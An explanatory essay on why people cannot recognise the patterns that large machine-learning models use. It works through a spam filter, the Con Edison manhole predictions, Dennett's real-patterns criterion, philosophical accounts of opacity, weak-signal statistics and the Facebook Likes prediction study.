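# Why people cannot recognise the patterns that large predictive models use, and how those patterns are inspected

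## How a model turns thousands of measurements into a prediction

A predictive model is a formula that takes measurements of a case and returns a guess about something people do not yet know about it, such as whether an email is spam, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which word comes next in a text. In machine learning, people collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a computer program, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers in the formula until its guesses fit those outcomes. Such models often predict well even when nobody, including the people who built them, can say which patterns in the data the predictions depend on. A model is usually called opaque when people have full access to it and still cannot say why it gives its outputs. They may be unable to trace the computation, put the pattern into words, or see it in new cases.

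A fairly small example is a project from the 2000s in which Con Edison, New York City's electricity supplier, worked with researchers at Columbia University to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The researchers included Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist now at Duke University. The project's paper, *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (2010), describes the task as ranking Manhattan's manholes and service boxes by their vulnerability to fires, explosions and smoke. The data were poor. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes* (2026), Rudin recalls trouble tickets that were hard to make sense of, cable records going back to the 1880s and many tables with no documentation.

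Rudin started with 106 predictors and could tell Con Edison's managers why her program put some sites ahead of others. In *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand* (2013), Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier imagine that the system had instead generated 601 predictors, most with tiny weightings, which together made the model more accurate. They ask what Rudin could then have told the managers to persuade them to move a limited budget. Rudin never built such a model, but working through a much smaller one by hand helps show why the question is hard.

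### A spam score with three words

The measurements that go into a model are its input features. For an email, one might be the number of times "free" occurs, and for a manhole, the number of trouble tickets in the past year. A label is the known answer for a past case, such as spam or not spam for an email, or fire or no fire for a manhole. A weight, or parameter, is a number inside the model that determines how inputs affect the output. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's "predictors" are input features, and their "weightings" are weights.

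One of the simplest models multiplies each input feature by its weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the input features, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant, the score of a message that contains none of the words. Take a message with "free" in it twice, "winner" once and "meeting" once, and some invented weights:

| Term | Count | Weight | Contribution |
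|---|---|---|---|
| constant | – | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| free | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| winner | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| meeting | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Score** | | | **1.9** |

The filter also needs a threshold, a score above which it moves a message to the junk folder. With a threshold of 0, this message, which scores 1.9, goes to junk. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the estimated probability of spam. A score of 1.9 gives 0.87. An office that is especially worried about losing real mail might require 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, and the same message would then reach the inbox. Training sets the weights, but people usually choose the threshold, based on which mistakes are worse.

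Suppose the message was genuine after all, from a colleague arranging a meeting about a prize draw. Its label is 0, the model's output was 0.87, and the error is therefore 0.87. A common training rule for this kind of model multiplies the error by the count of each word and by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from that word's weight. The weight of "free" falls by 0.1 × 0.87 × 2, or about 0.17, to 1.03. "Winner" falls to 1.91, "meeting" to −1.59 and the constant to −1.09. With the new weights the same message scores 1.29, a probability of 0.78. That is still wrong, but less so. The program then moves on to the next message, and it goes through the whole collection many times until the error stops falling. (For a spam message that scored too low, the same rule pushes the weights up.)

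The weight of "meeting" changed too, even though the word was already moving the score in the right direction. The rule adjusts the weight of every word in the message without working out which word caused the error.

A low error on the training messages is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a model with enough weights can fit patterns that occur in the training messages only by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* describes this fault, overfitting, as the mistaken identification of patterns in a dataset, and notes that success on one dataset does not guarantee success on another. The standard check is to test the model on held-out data, which are examples the developers kept out of training. In cross-validation, they repeat the check, holding out a different part of the data each time.

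Rudin's team ran such a test. According to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), Con Edison could have cut manhole events in the unseen period by up to 44% if it had acted on the top 10% of the ranked list. Picking a tenth of the manholes at random would have covered about 10% of events. The 44% figure assumes that every inspection or repair would have prevented the event.

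The usual measure of a ranking is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which does not depend on where anyone puts the threshold. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The manhole figure allows a rough estimate. Assume that events are rare, that the top tenth of the list held 44% of the manholes that went on to have one, and that the order within the top tenth, and within the rest, was random. In a random pair of one manhole with an event and one without, the first is in the top tenth with probability 0.44 and the second with probability of about 0.10. In about 40% of pairs (0.44 × 0.90), only the first is in the top tenth, so the pair is ranked correctly. In another 55%, both are in the same group, and half of those pairs are in the right order by chance. This gives an AUC of about 0.67. A real ranking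 would probably have some useful order within the groups as well, and so a higher AUC. Even with an AUC of 0.67, the ranking would put more than four times as many of the manholes that had events in the top tenth as chance would.

### The program that people write and the model that they do not

When conventional software does something odd, an engineer can trace through the code and find the rule responsible. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier give the example of an autopilot that pitches a plane five degrees higher when a sensor detects a surge in humidity. The rule behind this may be a bad one, but a person wrote it, presumably for a reason.

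Machine learning involves two objects, a learning program and a trained model, where conventional software has one. People write the learning program. For the spam score above, it would take perhaps twenty lines to compute the score, compare it with the label, shift the weights and repeat. The trained model is the formula together with the weights that remain when the program stops. The program, not a person, set the weight for "free" to 1.03. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the researcher Ian Lowrie, who describes machine learning as building programs that "develop their own analytic or descriptive approaches" to data, in contrast to ready-made procedures such as rule-based deduction.

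This is why a programmer can know all the code without knowing the pattern. The same twenty lines of code will produce one set of weights from a hospital's mail, a different set from a bank's mail, and a model of fires from manhole records. The code is the same in all three cases, so it cannot contain the pattern. It determines what kind of formula training can produce (here, a weighted sum) and how training arrives at it, while the rest depends on the data.

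A trained model is still only arithmetic, and a patient person could follow every multiplication. For the spam filter with three words, this takes a minute. But the trace ends at the number 1.03, which was chosen only because it lowered the error on a particular set of messages, whereas the autopilot's trace ends at a rule that somebody chose for a reason.

The learning program can also be much simpler or much more complex than the model it produces. Twenty lines of code can produce a model with millions of weights. Kingery, in *Faculty Cynthia Rudin Wins $1 Million Artificial Intelligence Prize, A 'New Nobel'*, describes Rudin's later methods as sophisticated code for designing formulas that may fit in a few lines on an index card. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier somewhat blur this distinction between program and model. As evidence that big data exceeds human understanding, they cite Google's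 flu predictor, which came out of a test of 450 million mathematical models. Yet the result was a correlation between flu and a handful of search terms, which is easy to read. Their other example, Google Translate, fits the claim better. It draws on billions of pages to choose between "lumière" and "léger" for the English word "light", and both the resulting model and the process that produced it are too complex for a person to read.

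### Layers of learned features

In a weighted sum, each occurrence of "free" adds the same amount to the score whatever else the message contains. But "free" and "winner" might each be harmless alone and a strong sign of spam together, and no choice of weights for the separate words can fully represent that.

A neural network gets round the limitation by computing intermediate quantities before the final score. Let each input feature be 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not, and define

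h = max(0, free + winner − 1)

h is 1 if both words occur and 0 if only one does. The final score can include h with a large weight of its own, so that the two words together affect the score in a way that neither does separately. When a network arrives at a quantity like h in training, that quantity is a learned feature, meaning a property that the network computes from the input features. People decide how many learned features there are and how they connect, and training sets the weights inside them. As before, training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. It uses backpropagation to calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the final error.

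A second layer takes the learned features of the first as its inputs, a third takes those of the second, and so on. If the original inputs are pixels, a first-layer feature might have a high value wherever a small patch of the image is light on one side and dark on the other. A later feature might combine several of these edges into a curve or an outline.

A weighted sum over 1,000 words has 1,001 parameters, counting the constant. Adding two layers of 100 learned features each between the words and the score raises the total to 110,301. The change in what each weight represents matters more than this increase. In the weighted sum, every weight except the constant belongs to one word, and its sign shows whether that word raises or lowers the score. In the network, the word "free" has 100 weights, one for each learned feature in the first layer, and the effect of each on the score depends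 on weights in later layers and on the other words in the message. The learned features also have no names, so an engineer who inspects the network finds only a label such as "feature 37 of layer 2" and a row of numbers.

### From a few thousand weights to a trillion

A word-count spam filter may have a few thousand weights. Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Only some are active because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step of computation uses only four of them plus one that is always on (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026).

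Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 online on 29 October 2026, so anyone with enough storage can download them all. At one weight per second, a person could read the 5,000 weights of a spam filter in under an hour and a half. Reading all of Mistral Large 4's weights would take about 33,000 years, and reading only the active ones would take about 1,600 years.

The model's release also shows how developers change a system of this size. Mistral had offered a preview version earlier in the month. By the company's own figures, three more weeks of reinforcement learning helped raise the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding work, by 13 percentage points to 41%. This form of training rewards good outcomes instead of comparing outputs with labels. The engineers ran more training rather than finding the weights responsible for coding and correcting them by hand.

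Even a small model can be hard to explain. A person can read 601 weights aloud in about ten minutes, but doing so would have given Rudin little to tell the managers. Nobody chose the weights, so nobody can say what each one was for. When hundreds of small contributions add up to a high score, no short list of them accounts for it. The weights also depend on one another. If two words nearly always appear together, training can put the weight on either word or divide it between them, with almost the same predictions, so a small weight does not prove that a word is unimportant. Nor does a weight show why a pattern holds. If manholes with more trouble tickets catch fire more often, the cables there may be worse, or the crews there may simply write more tickets. Larger models add to these difficulties because they have too many weights for anyone to read, and layers add learned features that have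 no names.

The Con Edison project had this kind of trouble even though its models were tiny by present standards. Rudin told AIhub that she first tried a black-box method, whose workings people could not follow, and it "was a disaster" because its suggestions for what to repair made no sense. She switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who could then point out mistakes in the models and the data. This approach produced more accurate predictions than the black boxes had. In Kingery's article, she credits the gain to the interpretability of the process, not to "any bigger or fancier machine learning model".

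This is hard to reconcile with the story of the 601 predictors, which rests on the assumption that the less readable model is more accurate. But the evidence against it is one researcher's recollection of one project with unusually messy records, and neither article gives figures for the comparison. The extra 495 predictors might well have helped if the data had been cleaner and had included more past fires. The managers would then have had to choose between a list they could understand and one that predicted more fires.

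## What it means for a pattern to be real and for a person to recognise it

If a manager at Con Edison could not understand a model with 601 predictors, the model might have fitted coincidences in the old trouble tickets, or it might have found a real regularity in a form that nobody there could understand. In practice, held-out data helps to distinguish these cases. But a real regularity that nobody can understand sounds odd, because people ordinarily think of a pattern as something that somebody sees. Whether the idea makes sense depends on what "real" and "recognise" mean.

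### Dennett's dots

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test for whether a pattern is really there. The essay is about whether beliefs exist, but it starts with six small pictures that he calls frames. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars. It also added random noise, more to some frames than to others. In one frame the bars are nearly perfect. Another is so noisy that nobody could tell it from dots scattered at random.

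Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who cannot see it. The safe method is to list the dots one by one. Dennett calls this list the bit map, and for 900 dots it takes 900 bits. The nearly perfect frame can be sent in fewer bits as "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" plus a list of the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it.

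The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

This comes to 73 bits for 1% noise and 730 for 25%. At 50%, where every dot is random, it is the full 900, and describing the bars only adds to the total. By Dennett's test, a frame with 25% noise therefore still contains the bars only if the sender can describe them in fewer than 170 bits. A compact code needs far fewer than that, but the English sentence, at eight bits a letter, needs more.

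Because the choice of code affects the length of a description, Dennett requires in a footnote that the names for frames belong to a general system. Otherwise, a sender could call the six frames A to F and transmit any of them with one letter, which would make the test too easy to pass. A system with a name for every possible frame needs names as long as the bit map. By the same reasoning, a vocabulary made up to suit one set of data must count as part of the description.

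The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the plain bars and accepts frequent misses. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he misses only about 5% of the time. But each bet takes him a lot of calculation. Both get rich, and Jones may do better because he can place more bets. Rudin's 106 predictors and the imagined 601 would be related in much the same way, if the extra 495 did predict more fires.

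### A trained model as a description

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) applies Dennett's criterion to machine learning. It treats a list of every detail of the inputs and their labels as the equivalent of the bit map. A trained model is a compact rule for getting from inputs to labels, so the paper describes training as a search for real patterns.

Information theory makes the link between predicting and describing exact. If a model gives the true label a probability p, an efficient code can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. For the email that the spam filter rated 0.87 likely to be spam, the label takes 0.2 bits if the email is spam and 2.9 bits if it is genuine. Without a model, and with equal numbers of spam and genuine messages, every label takes 1 bit. A filter that is always 95% sure, and right 95% of the time, averages 0.29 bits per label, so a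 million labels take about 290,000 bits instead of 1,000,000. Better prediction therefore shortens the total description, provided that describing the model takes fewer bits than the model saves.

None of this shows what the pattern is. Pizzochero and Ratti write that real patterns "cannot be inspected directly", and they instead examine how a network groups its inputs internally. In their example, a network was trained on tissue slides from one hospital and tested on slides from another. It probably picked up both signs of cancer and traces of how the first hospital prepares its slides.

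### Tracing, naming and perceiving

When people say that they recognise the pattern behind a prediction, they may mean that they can trace it, name it or perceive it. Tracing it means following the computation from the inputs to the output. Naming it means describing it in human terms, briefly enough that someone else could use the description. Perceiving it means picking it out in new cases, with or without being able to say how.

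A person can trace every step of a weighted sum with 2,000 terms without being able to name the pattern it detects. At ten seconds a term, scoring one message with a calculator takes about five and a half hours. Even then, the person can only say what the formula responds to by reading out the whole formula.

People can also recognise patterns that they can't fully describe, such as faces. Most people can find a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it. Chess players have a similar skill that depends on knowledge. According to Dennett, experts take in a position from a real game at a glance and recall it accurately, but they do much worse with the same pieces in random positions. Novices find both boards equally hard.

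A person can also name a pattern without perceiving it. Dennett suggests writing one of his noisy frames in hexadecimal, where each digit from 0 to F stands for four dots. A clean frame would begin FFC00 FFC00 FFC00 FFC00, and most readers would notice the repetition. With 25% noise, about two-thirds of the digits change, and a 7 or a B does not look like an altered F. A reader who knows that the digits encode five noisy bars can name the pattern but cannot see it in the digits, although the same reader would see it immediately if the dots were printed in black and white.

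Whether a person needs to name a pattern or perceive it depends on the job. Con Edison's managers needed a name for the pattern so that they could justify a budget, whereas a radiologist who has to find a tumour without the computer's help needs to perceive the pattern.

### Opacity, and what would count as transparency

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps its model to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason.

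Publishing a model removes the secrecy and training in programming removes the illiteracy, but neither does much to reduce the mismatch. When Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 online, engineers had a trillion numbers that they were allowed to read and had the skills to read, but they were hardly closer to knowing what the numbers meant. A model that stays opaque to people with full access is opaque because of the mismatch.

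*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) attributes the difficulty to two properties of the models, their many input features and their nonlinearity. A simple model of cancer risk by age is a line on a graph, with the equation Y = rX + b. A model with thousands of input features has no graph that a person could see, and a neural network cannot be written as a weighted sum because it has nonlinear steps. People also cannot name the pattern in the formula with 2,000 terms, which is a weighted sum, so the difficulty can arise without nonlinearity.

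*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell does not define opacity itself. The essay treats the mismatch as a variant of an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant varies between people. For example, one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another would skip.

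Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through so many steps so fast that no person or group could in practice reproduce them. The difficulty there is mainly in tracing the steps. But he also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The trace would be complete, but nothing in it would be labelled as turbulence or temperature, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise them in the mountain of computer tape. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) extends Humphreys's idea to language models. It adds that a running copy of a model such as Opus 4.8 seems to have no clear access to its own workings, which suggests that asking the model is not a reliable way to find out how it works.

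The computer scientist Zachary Lipton instead asked what would make a model transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses "simulatability" for transparency of the entire model, "decomposability" for transparency of its individual components, such as parameters, and "algorithmic transparency" for transparency of the training algorithm. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) makes the first two measurable. A model is simulatable if a person given the inputs can reproduce the output within a reasonable error and a reasonable time. The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about the outputs of formulas. For decomposability, they asked how a formula behaves when one of its variables moves through an interval.

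Researchers have not agreed on the size at which a model stops being simulatable. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) repeats Lipton's view that the limit varies between users, but only by a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. In practice, researchers keep their models small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that they count as simulatable.

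Simulatability roughly means that a person can trace the whole calculation within a limited time, as they can with the three-word spam filter but not with the 2,000-term formula. The long formula is arguably still decomposable, because each weight belongs to one word, although the weights of overlapping words depend on one another. But a person could understand all 2,000 terms and still have no name for what they add up to. Lipton's terms also leave out perception. Many people can spot spam at a glance but could not calculate a spam score.

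### Real patterns in a vocabulary that people lack

Under these definitions, a pattern can be real even if no person can recognise it. For a pattern to be real, the data must have a short description in some vocabulary, meaning the concepts, units and operations the description uses. To name the pattern, people need a short description in their own vocabulary, and to perceive it, they need senses or training that let them pick it out. People may not have the vocabulary that makes the description short.

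Dennett writes that creatures with different sense organs or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to people, and that these patterns "would be there all along". He also says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that "indiscernible pattern" comes close to a contradiction. The two remarks are consistent if the observer need not be human. His argument therefore supports the existence of patterns that people cannot recognise, but not of patterns that nothing could recognise.

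*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) makes a similar point about images. There are 2ⁿ black-and-white images of n pixels, and a huge fraction of them look like noise to people. Roberts uses "noise" for any image without meaning to humans, including some that may have structure nobody would notice. By Dennett's test, though, most of these images cannot have structure, because there are too few short descriptions for them all. Fewer than one image in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the image itself.

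Encrypted text is a good test of the argument. A novel of 500,000 characters fills 4 million bits. If it is encrypted with a modern cipher and a 128-bit key, the result looks random to anyone without the key, and for a good cipher nobody knows a practical way to distinguish it from random bits. It still has a shorter description, made up of the compressed novel (perhaps a million bits), the key and the cipher program. The pattern is therefore real by Dennett's criterion, but people without the key cannot recognise it in any of the three senses.

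The encrypted text on its own contains no pattern, however, if the key is random, the same length as the novel, and used only once. Any description based on the novel must then also include 4 million bits of key, which makes it longer than the encrypted text. Dennett's criterion thus distinguishes between two texts that look equally meaningless to a person without the key.

Encryption shows that a real pattern can be practically impossible to find, but the patterns that models find may be different. Text encrypted with a good cipher decrypts to gibberish if even one bit of the key is wrong, so nobody can find the key by gradually improving a guess. Training reduces a model's error in small steps, so it can find only patterns for which a partly right answer already reduces the error. A partial description of those patterns in human terms might also be useful.

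People's failure to find a pattern in a network's weights is not evidence that the network has found a deep one. Roberts reports that many deep networks can learn completely random labels for images of noise, which no human could do. Suppose someone tosses a coin to label each of 50,000 such images and trains a large network until it gets all of them right. Nobody can explain the network's weights, just as nobody might be able to explain those of a good cancer detector. But the labels almost certainly contain no real pattern, because a series of coin tosses hardly ever has a description much shorter than itself. On new images labelled the same way, the network will be right about half the time.

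(If a computer made the tosses, the labels strictly do have a short description. Dennett notes that computers produce "random" numbers with a little subroutine, and anyone who has it can generate the same series. The network has memorised the labels without finding the subroutine.)

### Learning the description and counting the weights

One objection is that people can learn any short description. If its vocabulary is unfamiliar, someone can explain it, and the explanation does not get longer as the data grow. This rests on a theorem that translating from one general-purpose description language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits. The chess players learned to see positions that they could not see as novices, and researchers have had some success in training people to see features that a model uses.

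This is a fair point, so "unrecognisable" has to mean unrecognisable to particular people at a particular time, as in Humphreys's definition of opacity. But "short" in Dennett's sense only means shorter than the data. A million-bit description of a billion bits of data captures a very strong pattern and is still as long as a novella in which every character matters. People could work through a printout of it with a pencil, which would be tracing. The fixed overhead of translation can also be large. Some descriptions are short to state but take a long time to carry out. A programmer could learn the random-number subroutine in an afternoon and would still have to do the calculation to know the next number.

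The other objection is that a model with billions of weights is not a short description of anything. Even the small network Pizzochero and Ratti used, a standard design called ResNet18, has about 11 million weights, which take up some 350 million bits at 32 bits each. They trained it on up to 32,000 small images, whose labels can be listed in 32,000 bits, so the weights are about 11,000 times longer than the list. Pizzochero and Ratti instead compare the weights with a list that also includes every pixel, which is longer than the weights at about 7 billion bits. But the network does not reproduce the pixels, and anyone who uses it has to supply the image. The labels alone therefore seem the fairer comparison, and by that measure the weights compress nothing.

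A different way of counting avoids the problem. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images and the same learning program, with the same starting weights. For each image, both programs calculate the probability of each possible label, and the sender transmits the actual label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the programs gave it. Both programs then train on that label. The receiver ends up with the same trained model as the sender, without the sender transmitting any weights. The full description is the learning program plus the coded labels. For a million emails and the filter that is right 95% of the time, the description takes about 290,000 bits for the labels, a few thousand for twenty lines of code, and some extra for the poor guesses at the start. Random labels would still take an average of 1 bit or more each, however many weights the model had.

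So a model with billions of weights can still have found a real pattern, if it predicts labels that it has not yet seen. Testing on held-out data checks the same thing. The short description is the learning program together with the coded labels. The objection is correct that the weights are not that description, but no one can recognise the pattern by reading the program and the coded labels either.

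Physics is easier to understand because its theories need few numbers. Roberts calls this sparsity, meaning that a useful theory has far fewer parameters than the experiments it describes. A theory of 100 particles would need about 10³⁰ numbers if every possible group could interact with its own strength. It needs 4,950 if only pairs interact, and about 200 if the particles sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours. If the strengths are also the same everywhere, a few numbers are enough. Training a spam filter or a cancer detector does not require the pattern it finds to be that simple.

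## Why many weak signals predict well and cannot be read

A real pattern can consist of thousands of slight tendencies that together predict very well, even though each is nearly useless alone. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier had something like this in mind when they imagined the 601 manhole predictors.

### Adding up 2,500 weak signals

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a laboratory takes 2,500 blood measurements from each person to tell people with a certain disease from healthy people. Within each group, every measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average differs between the two groups by d = 0.05. If people's heights had a standard deviation of 7 cm, a difference of this size would be 3.5 mm. The measurements are independent within each group, so one gives no information about another.

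If we add up p of the measurements, after reversing the sign of any that are lower in sick people, the averages of the two groups differ by pd. The standard deviation of the sum grows only to √p, because high and low values partly cancel out. The groups are therefore pd/√p, or d√p, standard deviations apart.

The AUC follows from this. If someone picks one sick and one healthy patient at random, the difference between their sums has an average of pd and a standard deviation of √(2p), since both sums vary. The chance that the sick patient has the higher sum is

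AUC = Φ(d√p/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Measurements (p) | Separation (d√p) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 2,500 | 2.50 | 0.96 |

A doctor who asks why the model flagged a patient might get a list of the ten most important measurements. Those ten alone give an AUC of 0.54, and the model would still have an AUC of 0.96 without them. No other ten would do better, because every measurement is equally informative.

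Whether people could name this pattern depends on the directions of the differences. If all 2,500 measurements are higher in sick people, "slightly high on everything" is a good name. If half are higher and half are lower, in no order that anyone recognises, the description has to list all 2,500 directions, so people can trace the rule but not name it.

### Learning the weights from past cases

The laboratory would not know these directions in advance, so training has to estimate them. A simple way is to weight each measurement by the difference between the two group averages in past data. With n patients in each group, this estimate equals d plus a random error whose typical size, the standard error, is √(2/n). For n = 200 the standard error is 0.1, twice the true difference.

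With so few patients, nobody could tell a single measurement from noise. The usual significance test, which lets through 5% of useless measurements, would let through about 8% of these. Some 31% of the weights would even have the wrong sign. But the weighted sum still works fairly well on new patients. Each weight is right on average, so the gap between the groups averages pd², while the variance of the sum is about p(d² + 2/n). The separation is then

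√p · d²/√(d² + 2/n)

This comes to 1.12 for n = 200, and the AUC is about 0.79, because the 69% of weights with the right sign have a larger combined effect than the rest. With 3,200 patients in each group, the standard error falls to 0.025, only about 2% of the weights have the wrong sign, and the AUC rises to 0.94. The AUC rises because the model now has nearly the right weight for each measurement, although the measurements themselves are no more informative.

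At n = 200, a list of the top ten measurements would be misleading as well as incomplete. The ten largest estimates would average about 0.35, seven times the true difference, because ranking by size selects the estimates that chance has inflated most. If a second laboratory repeated the study with 400 new patients, its top ten would show similarly large differences but would most likely share no measurements with the first list.

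### What correlation does to the sum and to the weights

The AUC of 0.96 depends heavily on the measurements being independent. Suppose instead that every pair has a correlation of ρ = 0.01, perhaps because all the values rise a little when a patient is dehydrated, and that all are higher in the sick. The random variation no longer cancels so well, and the separation becomes

d√p/√(1 + (p − 1)ρ)

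For 2,500 measurements this is 0.49 instead of 2.5, and the AUC drops from 0.96 to about 0.64, roughly what 100 independent measurements would give. Even a million measurements would leave the AUC at 0.64. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice on a graph or to detect in a few hundred patients, and real measurements are often much more strongly correlated.

The loss is so large because dehydration and the disease change the sum in the same direction. If half the measurements were higher in the sick and half were lower, the model would add the first half and subtract the second, the effect of dehydration would cancel out, and the AUC would stay at 0.96. So the number of weak signals alone doesn't show how well they will predict together.

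Strong correlation between features also makes their individual weights unstable, as with two words that nearly always appear together in emails. In an ordinary regression with two features whose correlation is r, the variance of each weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. For r = 0.99 the factor is about 50, so the standard error is seven times as large. The sum of the two weights remains well determined. (The same instability affects methods that give each input a score for its contribution to a prediction.)

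### Pairs, triples and larger combinations

Even without learned features, a model can represent combinations such as "free" and "winner" together, if the weighted sum includes products of features:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

If xᵢ goes up by 1, the score now changes by wᵢ plus the sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ over all the other features, so a feature's effect differs from case to case. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At ten seconds each, reading the pairs without a break would take 58 days, and reading the triples would take more than 50 years.

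Shortening the list to features that predict something individually can discard the pattern. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent, each is "yes" half the time, and a disease is present exactly when they differ. Each feature has an AUC of 0.5 on its own, but together they predict the disease perfectly. Testing all 499,500 pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because about 25,000 would pass a 5% significance test even if all were noise. A neural network doesn't test pairs one by one, because each of its learned features can combine hundreds of inputs.

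### A spam filter and a digit reader

*How the machine "thinks"*, by Burrell, examines working models, including a spam filter with a dictionary of 1,899 words. The words that a reader finds suspicious do not decide how this filter classifies a message. The word "our" has a weight of 0.50, towards spam. Many readers would look for "Nigeria" first, because they know the fraud in which a stranger in Nigeria offers a share of a fortune. Its weight is about −0.002, which counts very slightly in favour of the message being genuine and is about 250 times smaller than the weight of "our".

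The weight of "Nigeria" may be near zero because the word appears in few training messages, which gives training little opportunity to move it. "Our" appears in a great many, and companies that want to sell something probably use it more than friends do. The filter only computes a weighted sum of words, so it cannot use the story about a stranger and a fortune that a person follows when reading the message. It is still much easier to read than the invented blood test, because some of its weights are fairly large and each belongs to an ordinary word. Burrell's example shows that people can read a model's weights and find that the reasons they would have given play almost no part in the model.

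Her other example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. She compared two training runs on the same data and found that the weights differed. Training normally starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to different solutions that work about equally well. Part of the difference between two runs can be just the order of the learned features, since ten features in a layer can be arranged in 3.6 million ways without changing the output. But the runs may also have learned different features, so an engineer who worked out what one feature does in the first run could not assume that the second run had a counterpart. An explanation of particular weights may therefore describe a single run and reveal little about handwriting.

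### What Facebook Likes predict

The best-known study of weak signals in human behaviour used Facebook Likes, which users give to pages about things such as bands, products or jokes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, along with profile details, survey answers and psychological test results from some of them. They put the Likes in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked the page and 0 otherwise. Only about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1.

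They then reduced the table with singular-value decomposition, a method that replaces the columns with a much smaller number of weighted sums, called components, while keeping as much of the variation as possible. For most traits they used 100 components and fitted a formula of the form

score = a + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

They used only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, because fewer users had supplied that information. Each component is a weighted sum of all the Likes, so the formula for a trait could also be written with 55,814 weights, one for each Like. They checked the predictions with tenfold cross-validation.

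| Distinction | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

For traits measured on a scale, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The figure for openness was close to the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of the same personality test.

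The abstract describes the AUC of 0.88 as telling gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread because each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. In the sample, only 4.3% of men counted as gay, based on the "Interested in" field of their profiles. If the scores follow bell curves and someone flags the 4.3% of men with the highest scores, about four in ten of those flagged would be gay, roughly nine times the base rate.

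Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page such as "Being Gay", so the predictions relied mostly on more popular but less informative Likes, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and ran the predictions on random subsets of their Likes. Even one Like gave somewhat better results than guessing, and each further Like improved them by a smaller amount. Avoiding a few obvious pages would therefore hardly keep a trait private.

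Some of the most predictive Likes made no sense to people. Among the best predictors of high intelligence were "Science", "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries", and Kosinski and colleagues could see no obvious connection between intelligence and fries. There may be no lasting connection, because only 1,350 users had taken the intelligence test, and searching thousands of Likes with so few scores will turn up some strong correlations by chance, as in the top ten of the blood test. Cross-validation supports the prediction from all the components together, but it doesn't support an explanation of any one Like.

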